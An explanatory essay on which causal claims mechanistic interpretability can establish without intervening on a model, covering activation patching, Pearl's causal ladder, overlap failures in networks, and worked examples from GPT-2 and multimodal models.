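# What interpretability can establish causally without interventions on the model

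## Causal questions about a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers it computes internally. Many of the field's claims are causal. When a researcher says that one part of a language model produced an answer, or that some internal pattern makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the claim implies that changing that part or pattern would have changed the output. The usual test, called activation patching, is to overwrite an internal value while the model runs and see how the output changes. This takes a new run for every part tested, and large models have many parts. Other methods require less computation because they only read the values a model computes, or its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training), without changing them. The question is how many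 causal claims these methods can settle.

### The forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A forward pass is one run of such a model from text to prediction. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. At every token position it keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with every component reading from it and adding its output back. A component here means any part of the network treated as a unit, and an activation is any value the network computes internally while processing an input.

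Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head compares the current position with earlier ones, assigns each a weight, and copies over a transformed, weighted mix of what it finds there. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time and apply a nonlinear function to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a full layer as two updates to the stream x:

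x′ = x + Attention(x)
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable.

The final stream is the sum of the token's vector, every head's output and every MLP layer's output. (Zhang and colleagues leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic.) The terms can't be treated as independent, because a head in layer 9 computes its term from what layers 0 to 8 wrote. Changing an early term therefore changes the later ones too.

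The standard example in the field is a grammatical task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. The task is a useful example because it can be solved in three steps: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The paper's main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

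That number is less impressive than it looks because the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. The gap probably comes from different prompts and a different standard of success, since it is easier for the right name to get a higher probability than one rival name than to get the highest probability in the whole vocabulary.

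### A network is a structural causal model

Causal inference, the study of how to learn about causes from data, typically represents systems like this with a structural causal model. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this model as a set of background variables that come from outside the system, a set of internal variables, a function for each internal variable that computes it from other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

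A neural network fits the definition with nothing left over. The prompt is the background variable, the activations are the internal variables, the layers supply the functions, and whatever collection of prompts one studies supplies the distribution. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write out a miniature case, a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Three neurons compute

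Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the output is half the sum of the three. For the inputs 5 and 3 the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Now intervene and set Y₁ to 0. The output falls to 4, so on this input Y₁ was worth 1. Nobody needs an experiment to find that out, because the functions are there on the page.

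Researchers who study causes rarely have access to the mechanisms, as we do with a neural network. An epidemiologist, for example, never sees the functions that link a drug to a recovery. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute or simulate the causal facts. Geiger and colleagues likewise say that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about networks, but we lack an account a person can follow. Computing an answer also takes time, because in a transformer, answering "what if this head had written something else?" means rerunning all the later layers, which is what activation patching does.

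### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, usually called rungs of a ladder. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, uses a chat model's refusal of harmful requests as its example.

On the first rung, association, the question is whether certain activations occur together with refusal. A researcher runs many prompts, records a layer's activations h and whether the model refused, and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. If h helps to predict refusal, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might, for example, detect violent vocabulary and cause both h and the refusal.

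The second rung is intervention. The researcher sets h to a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the model run, and compares p(refusal | do(h = h̃)) with the ordinary rate. A difference shows that this change affects refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show whether the change would affect refusal on a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training), or whether other parts of the model could serve the same function.

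Counterfactual questions are on the third rung and concern a single run. For example, after a particular jailbreak succeeds, we can ask what change to h would have made the model refuse that same prompt.

Joshi and colleagues hold that patching alone reaches only the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, which covers interventions but not counterfactuals. A counterfactual requires holding fixed all the background factors behind a run, and they argue that standard patching lacks the structural model needed to do this. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where nobody knows everything about a patient, but a network's background factors are the prompt and, if the model samples its output, a random seed, and the researcher has both. A patched run on the jailbreak prompt therefore seems to answer the counterfactual about that prompt, provided the question is about activations. The objection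 still applies to claims about concepts, such as "had the model recognised the request as harmful", because nobody has the structural functions for those concepts.

Evidence from a lower rung does not in general settle a question on a higher one, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove for almost all structural causal models. Researchers often write as if it did. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used wording a reader could take as stronger than the method supported, or 47% after allowing for conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are rough because language models did most of the coding and people checked only part of it.

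### What a claim is about, and whether the evidence fixes it

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a claim is about, as distinct from the procedure for estimating it. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it.

Bareinboim and colleagues made up a population in which a drug lowers the survival rate. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. But in the hospital records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. The drug looks good in the records because doctors prescribe it mainly to people with high blood pressure, which in this population is a sign of natural resistance to the disease.

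The gap in survival between takers and non-takers (about +42 percentage points) and the effect of giving everyone the drug (−15 points) are different estimands. The records identify only the first, because a population with different mechanisms could produce identical records even if the drug worked there. The effect becomes identifiable if the records also include each patient's blood pressure and we assume that doctors based their prescriptions on nothing else related to survival. Adding blood pressure without that assumption would not be enough. With it, we can compare takers with non-takers separately among patients with high blood pressure and among the rest, then average the two differences, weighted by group size, to get −15 points.

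### Activation patching, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For the indirect object task, the source prompt can be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The destination prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", which changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John".

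1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the destination prompt and note the logit difference, which should now favour "John".
3. Run the destination prompt again. When the computation reaches the component under test, overwrite its activation with the saved one, let everything after it run as normal, and note the logit difference again.

If the third run's output has moved towards "Mary", the component carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. The first two runs can be reused for every component, but the third tests only one, so the researcher repeats it for each. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) identifies this repetition as the computation that faster approximations try to avoid. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing them all takes 146 runs for one pair of prompts. Testing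 each head separately at each of the sentence's 14 or so tokens takes about 2,000 runs, and a general claim needs more than one pair of prompts.

The result of patching depends on the choice of prompts and the direction of copying. Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only in having "Mary" or "Alice", patching traces where the model holds the names, but it misses a component that only registers that some name should come next, because that component responds the same way to both. Copying activations from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results, which happens when the effect of one component depends on the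 state of others.

Ablation, a related method, overwrites an activation with zero, an average or a random sample to remove its contribution. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name an attention head was carrying, but not the fact that it was carrying a name.

### Working without interventions

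A method is intervention-free if it overwrites no activation in the running model. Such a method can read activations, weights and gradients, and can run the model on any number of prompts. Recomputing the later layers from an altered activation counts as an intervention, even when done outside the running model, because it is equivalent to patching.

Changing a prompt from "John gave" to "Mary gave" is an intervention, but it supports causal conclusions only about the wording. Joshi and colleagues list inputs and activations as separate targets of intervention. Changing one word alters activations at that position and all later ones, in every layer, so we can't tell from the changed answer which of them mattered. Comparing prompts therefore counts as intervention-free with respect to the components, and it leaves questions about any single component open.

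Four kinds of evidence remain. The most familiar is recorded activations, which researchers collect by running many prompts and then search for patterns, with a probe or another method. This is first-rung evidence, and it makes no use of the fact that the functions are known.

A single forward pass provides more information when combined with the model's weights. The final residual stream is a sum, so one can take the vector an attention head added to it and compute how much that vector alone raises or lowers the logit for "Mary" or "John". Wang and colleagues did this for the heads they call name movers and found that the more such a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples).

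One can also study the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues show that each head splits into a query-key part, which determines where it attends, and an output-value part, which determines what it passes on if it attends there. Multiplying these matrices out describes how the head treats tokens in general, with no particular sentence in view. A test by Wang and colleagues comes close to this. They passed name tokens through the output-value matrices of the name movers, and the same name came out among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. (It is not quite weights alone, since they took the names as they stood after the first MLP layer.)

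Gradients are the fourth kind. A backward pass computes, for every activation at once, how fast the output would change if that activation changed slightly. Multiplying each slope by the difference between the activation's values under two prompts estimates the effect of patching that activation. Cirillo and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass to make these estimates for the whole model. The estimates can be inaccurate when a patch makes a large change, because a slope at one point predicts only the effect of small changes.

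Cirillo and colleagues describe a common division of labour in which observation suggests hypotheses and intervention tests them. This seems right for recorded activations, but less obviously so when researchers can also examine the weights, because the weights are the mechanism.

### The claims to be judged

The value of this evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. The weakest claim is decodability, which means that a probe can read some property, such as which name occurs twice, from a layer's activations. A property can be decodable whether or not the model uses it.

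A component's direct effect is the change in the output that it causes through its own contribution to the final sum, with all other components held fixed. Wang and colleagues measured a slightly broader effect using path patching, which lets a change reach the logits through MLP layers but not through other heads. Only a few heads near the end of the model had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counting from zero), pushed the output towards the correct name, and two others pushed it away.

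The total effect is the change in output when everything after the component can change in response, and it can be quite different from the direct effect. For example, four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the attention of the name movers away from "John". They matter a good deal to the answer, but they act through the name movers, so a table of direct effects would miss most of their effect.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour would fail without it. An attention head can write "Mary" into the output and still be unnecessary if other heads would write it once that head is removed.

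Wang and colleagues assembled 26 attention heads into a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. When a circuit reproduces the behaviour, this shows that one such circuit exists. Calling it "the" circuit implies that it is unique, and to establish that, a researcher has to rule out different circuits that would do as well.

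## Why recorded runs underdetermine causes and weights do not

All of these claims except decodability are about what would happen if part of the model were different. Recorded activations can't show whether such a claim is true without further assumptions, however many prompts a researcher records. The weights determine the answer, at least when the claim is about activations, though working it out may take as much computation as patching.

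### The causal hierarchy theorem

The limit on recordings follows from what Bareinboim and colleagues call the causal hierarchy theorem. A rung of Pearl's ladder collapses into a lower one if every structural causal model that has the same observable variables as the true model, and matches it on the lower rung, also matches it on the higher. If the second rung collapsed into the first, correlations alone would determine every causal effect. The theorem is that for almost all models no rung collapses.

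"Almost all" here means that the models where a collapse occurs have zero volume in the space of models, as a line has zero area on a sheet of paper. Each point in this space represents all the models that agree with one another on all three rungs. Models where a collapse occurs do exist, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has zero probability of being one.

For the step from correlation to intervention there are no exceptions at all. Given any model whose variables depend on each other, one can build a rival in which a single hidden background variable sets all the others, and none of the others affects anything. The rival reproduces every correlation, yet intervening on one of its variables never changes another. (If the true model has no dependencies, one can add one that doesn't show up in the data.)

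The theorem assumes that the scientist has data but not the mechanisms. Someone who can look inside the system and see its mechanisms can rule out all of these rivals at once.

### Three networks with identical logs

A small example shows why recorded runs underdetermine causes and weights do not. Three networks each read a number x and copy it into two components, so that h₁ = x and h₂ = x. Network A outputs h₁, B outputs h₂, and C outputs their average.

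| Network | Output | Log for x = 1 (h₁, h₂, output) | Output for x = 1 with h₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | h₁ | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | h₂ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| C | ½h₁ + ½h₂ | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

The logs match for every x, so no probe or other statistic computed from them can distinguish the three networks. But the first component is responsible for the whole output in A, none of it in B and half of it in C.

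Any network with output w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂ produces these same logs, for any value of w. Setting h₁ to 0 when x = 1 gives an output of 1 − w. If w is −1, removing the component raises the output from 1 to 2. The logs therefore do not even determine whether the component raises or lowers the output. A researcher with access to the weights can read w directly.

Real networks are rarely this neat, but they do contain components that perform the same function, such as the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

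### Why adjusting for the input does not help

In the hospital example, comparing patients with the same blood pressure recovered the true effect of the drug. The obvious repair for logs is to do the same with the input, which affects both the component and the output. The input even looks like an ideal variable to adjust for, since the log contains all of it and no other common cause can be hiding. The adjustment would be

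E[Y | do(H = h)] = Σₓ P(x) · E[Y | H = h, X = x],

where Y is the output, H the component's activation and X the input. In words, for each input, take the average output over runs in which the component had the value h, then average over inputs.

The component is a deterministic function of the input, so every run with x = 1 has h₁ = 1. The formula requires the average output over runs with x = 1 and h₁ = 0, but there are no such runs. The same problem arises for every input and every value of h except the one the network computes for that input.

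Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity, and it requires every kind of case to have some chance of each treatment. The invented hospital met this condition because doctors gave the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest, so each group included both treated and untreated patients. In a network the shares are always 100% and 0%. *Positivity* (2022) separates gaps that arise by chance in a small sample from gaps that arise because a treatment is impossible for some cases. A larger sample can fill the first kind, but a network has the second kind, which is a failure of identifiability.

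Researchers who study the effects of texts face the same problem. If the treatment is a property of the text itself, such as its tone, the text determines the treatment, so the probability of treatment given the text is 0 or 1, which violates overlap. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes adjusting for a summary of the text that keeps the information about common causes but drops enough detail to restore overlap.

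Adjusting for a summary of the prompt, instead of the whole prompt, lets a component's activation vary but usually doesn't isolate its effect. In the "Mary and John" task, for example, one might adjust only for the sentence template and let the names vary. Every other component that responds to names would then vary along with the one under study, and the comparison would mix their effects with its own. Separating them requires some variation in the prompt that reaches the output only through the component under study, which is hard to find in a transformer because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream.

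Adjusting for the other components is more promising. Suppose h₁ copies one number and h₂ copies a second, unrelated number. If we know that the output is a weighted sum of the two, ordinary regression on the logs recovers both weights. The regression works because the inputs produce many combinations of h₁ and h₂. But in networks A, B and C, the combination that matters (h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1) never occurs unless someone intervenes.

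One can also infer a causal graph from data by testing which variables become independent once others are known. Algorithms for this usually assume that the graph is faithful, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on circuits in toy networks, points out that no faithful graph exists over a network's activations, because each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. In all three networks, for example, h₂ adds no information about the output once h₁ is known, and h₁ adds none once h₂ is known.

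### Sampled tokens are an exception

Overlap does hold in one place in a language model, the sampling of the next token. When a model writes text, it usually turns its logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them. Given the preceding text, only those probabilities influence the draw, and anyone running the model can record them.

This amounts to a randomised trial. Bareinboim and colleagues describe randomisation as replacing a variable's usual function with a source of chance that is unrelated to everything else in the system. A sampler already is such a source. For a fixed preceding text c, a token T and any later outcome Y,

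E[Y | T = t, c] = E[Y | do(T = t), c].

We can identify the effect of a token choice on later text from ordinary runs. Suppose we sample 1,000 continuations from the same point in a model's solution to a maths problem. In 200 of them the next token is "Wait", and 150 of those (75%) reach the right answer. Of the other 800, 480 (60%) do. Writing "Wait" at that point therefore raises accuracy by about 15 percentage points over the model's usual alternatives, give or take 7 for sampling error. The difference can't be due to the model already being in a more careful state when it wrote "Wait", because every activation before the draw was the same in all 1,000 runs.

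Pooling runs from different preceding texts takes more care, since "Wait" may be more likely in harder problems. The standard correction is to divide each run's contribution by the probability its token had, which is valid because those probabilities are known. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a similar correction for patching experiments that test some interventions more often than others.

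This exception does not apply to a model that always picks its most likely token, because there is no randomness to exploit. Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens, so ordinary runs contain no evidence about the effects of picking them. Where the method works, it measures a token's effect on everything that follows, but does not identify which attention head or neuron carried that effect.

### What follows from knowing the weights

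Instead of randomising activations inside a forward pass, researchers can use the functions that compute them. The argument that the weights determine the result of every intervention on activations has three premises.

The weights and the architecture specify every function in the forward pass. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) explains that in networks made of MLP layers, the weights, biases and nonlinearity determine each neuron's function. Only someone who has the weights can rely on this. An outside user of a commercial model usually doesn't have them, and so has to infer causes from observations, as an epidemiologist does.

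The argument also assumes that an intervention leaves all the other functions alone. Overwriting an activation does this by definition, but the assumption fails for counterfactuals such as leaving a book out of the training data, which would change the weights themselves.

The remaining premise is that nothing besides the input and the intervention affects the result. Asiaee notes that a network has no internal randomness, so these two determine every activation and the output. Hardware can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, but this rarely matters for the effects that interpretability researchers measure.

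If all three conditions hold, each combination of prompt and intervention has exactly one possible output, which anyone can calculate, so the effect is identifiable without an experiment. An average effect also requires a set of prompts to average over, because the weights don't determine what users will type.

This calculation requires the same computation as activation patching. To find what network C outputs when h₁ is 0, we put 0 in place of h₁ and compute the rest, as a patched run does. That is why recomputing later layers from an altered activation counts as an intervention here. But the weights still determine the effect of changing h₁, because they specify the function that a patched run evaluates. A researcher with the weights already has that function, so patching differs from a drug trial, which provides information that nobody could have calculated beforehand.

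Algebra can sometimes give the effect of an intervention with less computation than rerunning the model. In the family of networks above, setting h₁ to any value c changes the output by w(c − x), so one formula replaces an unlimited number of patches. Similarly, in the network from Geiger and colleagues that finds the larger of two numbers, removing the first neuron lowers the output by half of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for every pair of positive inputs.

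The easiest causal effects to establish are those that must be zero. Heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small run in parallel, so patching head 9.6 can't change what head 9.9 computes at that position, whatever the prompt. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing an activation can't affect earlier positions either. Both facts follow from the architecture, whatever the weights are. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly remark that the knowledge in a causal diagram lies in its missing arrows.

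A change in layer 2 affects every later layer. There is a formula for the final output, but evaluating it takes about as much computation as running those later layers. To find the effect of changing a component in an early layer, a researcher has to rerun the model, accept an approximation, or try to prove a bound from the weights.

### The dispute over counterfactuals

Having the functions also bears on the third rung, which concerns what would have happened in one particular run. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In their example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in".

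Pearl answers counterfactual questions in three steps. Abduction infers the background factors behind what happened, action makes the change, and prediction works out the consequences with those factors held fixed. In these terms, Joshi and colleagues object that patching performs only the action step.

A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows why abduction can be hard. A coin flip decides who gets a treatment, and half the patients in each group recover. In one version, a hidden trait decides who recovers and the treatment does nothing. In the other, the treatment saves patients who have the trait and kills patients who lack it, in equal numbers. Every possible trial gives the same results in both versions. But a patient who was treated and died would have died anyway in the first version, while in the second the treatment was fatal. Telling the two apart would require seeing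 the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment.

Unlike a patient, a prompt can go through the same process twice. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that counterfactuals in structural causal models depend on noise terms being unobserved, so we must infer them from what happened, a step called abduction. A deterministic network with a fixed prompt has no such noise, so abduction only requires looking up the prompt. Running the later layers after the patch then gives the prediction, which answers the Eiffel Tower question.

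The formal basis for this reply is one of the rare exceptions to the hierarchy theorem. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that in a fully deterministic model, the results of interventions (the second rung) determine all counterfactuals (the third rung). Each intervention has only one possible outcome, so a list of those outcomes already contains every comparison between them. The paper also proves that no experiment could statistically verify an assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions. For a neural network, we can verify determinism by reading the code.

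Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when a study reports only averages. Suppose a patch leaves a model's refusal rate at 50% across a set of prompts. The patch may have changed no answers, or it may have switched every answer between refusal and compliance. As in the medical puzzle, the average doesn't show which happened. But the researcher ran each prompt separately, so can find out by keeping the individual results.

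If a model samples its output, determining what it would have written requires replaying the same random draws, which takes the seed and the sampler's code. The code matters because two samplers with identical probabilities can turn the same seed into different tokens once the logits change. Without the seed, a patched run can give at most a probability for each answer.

The objection still applies to claims about human-level concepts. One run can confirm or refute the claim that the answer would have been "Rome" if layer 5 had held its Colosseum values. But that run can't establish what the answer would have been if the model had taken the tower to be in Rome, because the Colosseum values may differ from the originals in much besides location, such as the age and type of the building. Many settings of layer 5 might count as taking the tower to be in Rome, and they may not all lead to the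 same answer.

The concept labels are also uncertain. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label holds only relative to the examples used to find it. If the honest texts in those examples are also the formal ones, a feature called "honesty" might equally be "formality". Fitting a high-level model to the data doesn't solve this. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the hierarchy theorem to such models, showing that matching the network's observed behaviour almost never guarantees matching its behaviour under intervention.

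A claim about a concept becomes testable once a researcher states which activations count as the concept and which values an intervention on it should set. The claim is then about activations, so the points above about weights apply to it. But this translation from concept to activations is a hypothesis that the weights don't specify.

### Certifying interventions nobody ran

Researchers can still propose several high-level explanations of a network and try to eliminate the wrong ones. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) ask whether the results of interventions already run can guarantee the results of those that haven't been run.

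Purely observational methods have a provable limit. If two candidate explanations fit the data equally well but disagree on 40% of the permitted interventions, any method that picks an explanation from the data must, in the worst case, be wrong on at least 20% of those interventions. More data of the same kind doesn't lower this figure unless it includes situations in which the two explanations make different predictions.

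The paper's procedure starts with a set of candidates that all fit the observations. It finds an intervention on which some of them disagree, tries it on the real system, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no permitted intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates. If the original candidates included the correct one, every remaining candidate must match it on all of those interventions, including the ones never tried. For networks A, B and C, setting h₁ to 0 when x = 1 is enough to leave a single candidate.

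Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that read handwritten digits in coloured ink, whose hue tracked the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based ones. The procedure needed 13.6 edits per image on average to certify what a network was responding to, and the certificates were correct whenever the true explanation was among the candidates.

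If the true network is not among the candidates, an intervention can certify the wrong candidate without any sign of error. Suppose the true network is a fourth one, D, whose output is the average of h₂ and the input, so half the signal bypasses both components. Its logs match those of the other three. Setting h₁ to 0 when x = 1 gives an output of 1, which eliminates A and C and certifies B. But B predicts that setting h₂ to 0 would give an output of 0, and in D the output is 0.5.

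Khanzadeh and colleagues found this failure in classifiers that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. As a check, they ran twenty extra randomly chosen interventions, which exposed only 69% of the affected certificates. In a network as small as D, reading the weights would have revealed the bypass immediately.

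## What correlations in activations can establish

Researchers often want to go beyond decoding information from recorded activations and identify the neurons responsible for a behaviour, or a direction that will change it. Correlations alone don't reliably identify either, but they are more useful when combined with assumptions about how the model encodes a concept.

### What a probe measures

To train a probe on labelled prompts, a researcher takes one layer's activations h and fits a vector of weights w and an offset b so that

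P(property present | h) = σ(w·h + b)

agrees with the labels as closely as possible. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on prompts left out of the training, the property is decodable at that layer.

A probe predicts well only if it does better than some baseline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, trained probes on ten models that handle both text and images. The models were given written walking directions, and the probes predicted whether the walker ended up ahead of the starting point or behind it. The probes were right 83% to 90% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer.

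Emu3 had the most accurate probe of any model (90%) but answered only 12% to 18% of questions about the same directions correctly. These were yes-or-no questions, so a score that low probably reflects trouble with the answer format as well as the reasoning. Still, Emu3's activations contained information about the directions that its answers did not reflect.

A probe can also reach high accuracy by detecting trivial differences between prompts. In the same study, a probe on all of a layer's activations distinguished navigation prompts from logic puzzles perfectly at every layer of one model, because the two kinds of prompt use different words. A probe that succeeds at every layer can't show which layers perform the task.

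### A common cause

A hypothetical small model reads prompts in English or French and replies in the language of the prompt. One of its neurons fires when a prompt contains an accented letter. Another fires on common French words such as "dans", and only this second neuron affects which language the model replies in.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 prompts are French and the rest are English, and accents appear in 450 of the French prompts and none of the English ones. A probe using only a neuron that detects accents correctly predicts the language of the reply for 450 French prompts and all 500 English ones, or 95% of the total. Yet setting that neuron to zero doesn't change the language of any reply. The language of the prompt causes both the neuron's activity and the language of the reply.

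The accent neuron may still do something else, such as help with spelling. So even when a model uses a decodable property, a probe can't show what the model uses it for.

### Neurons that discriminate but do not matter

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons responsible for literary style in GPT-2 Medium by comparing the model's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on imitations by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 had significantly different average activations on the two texts.

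If these neurons produced good style, removing them should have made the model's writing worse. The paper set the ten most discriminating neurons to zero one at a time, and the style score fell for only four of them. Removing 50 neurons from one layer at once raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997.

This is weak evidence that the writing improved. The paper measured style by surface features such as word length and punctuation, and generated text from only three prompts. Removing neurons from several layers at once made the score worse every time. The paper also reports the largest difference between the texts inconsistently, as 1.4 standard deviations in one place and 3.12 in another. The results still support a more modest claim, that a neuron's response to good prose did not predict even the direction of its effect on the model's own prose. This is not surprising, because the two texts differ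 in much besides quality and 83% of the neurons counted as discriminating between them.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) ran a better-controlled test on neurons that seem specific to a language. They used LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, and set the same number of neurons to zero for each of three selection methods. The first method chose neurons that were active mainly on text in the target language, the second chose neurons at random, and the third used relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides credit for it backwards through the network. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language after zeroing the neurons selected for that language.

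| Target language | Intact model | Chosen by activity | Chosen at random | Chosen by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.8% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 34.8% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 34.1% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| Vietnamese | 37.2% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 22.3% |

In all three languages, removing the neurons that were active on that language did less harm than removing random neurons. A likely reason is that a random sample includes neurons the model needs in every language. Selecting neurons by activity would therefore have produced a list of "Vietnamese neurons" that the model could do without when answering questions in Vietnamese.

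Relevance did much better for English and Vietnamese, though it uses the weights as well as recorded activations. The neurons it selected were also less specific to one language than the label "language-specific" suggests. The Vietnamese set cut accuracy to 35.2% in English and 28.2% in Chinese, and the Chinese set did less damage to Chinese than random neurons did.

### Directions that discriminate but do not matter

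A property may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often study directions in activation space instead of single neurons. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models trained on images use something visual when they reason about space in plain text. For each model, they averaged the activation vectors for text and for images separately, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get an axis v. To ablate the axis, they replaced each activation vector h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the part of h along v. They then compared how much accuracy fell on spatial tasks with how much it fell on logic tasks.

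In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model with a shared vocabulary for text and images, the probe and the ablation agree. At layer 5, h·v separated navigation prompts from logic prompts perfectly. Removing the axis there lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. But h·v was also 98% accurate on average from layer 7 to layer 15, so the probe alone would not have singled out layer 5.

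Correlational and interventional results disagree in BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding images and generating them. On the understanding route, h·v identified the type of prompt 73% of the time, well above what random directions achieved, but removing the axis caused no reliable harm specific to spatial reasoning. Removing 16 dimensions at once lowered scores more on logic tasks (32.3 points) than on spatial tasks (19.7 points). On the generation route, removing a single axis lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logic tasks.

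Qwen3-VL-8B has the opposite mismatch. Its axis separated the two kinds of prompt only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing the axis from the early layers lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7% without harming performance on a logic task.

The Qwen result is less surprising given that the axis was built to separate text from images, not different kinds of text. Still, anyone ranking directions by how well they separate the tasks would have discarded this axis. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether the direction that best reads out a property aligns with the direction that has the effect. This check helps explain a mismatch after the fact, but they needed ablations to find the direction that has the effect.

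### Measuring a concept and changing it

A probe's weights and a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, are lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers sometimes use one as the other. But rescaling a neuron requires opposite changes to the two. Suppose we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. The model's outputs stay the same, but the neuron's activations double. To get the same results as before, we have to double the steering vector's entry for that neuron and halve the probe's weight.

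*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no general rule can convert probe weights into steering vectors consistently under all such changes of description. The conversion needs an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles in activation space. People who add a probe's weights directly to an activation are using the Euclidean inner product, usually without justifying that choice.

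At the end of a language model there is a principled way to choose. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ for the final vector from which the model computes its logits, and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of word y. The logit of y is λ·γ(y), so

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The vector in brackets measures how strongly λ favours the female word over the male one. If the difference vectors for "woman" and "man" and other such pairs point in the same direction, that shared direction g measures gender in general.

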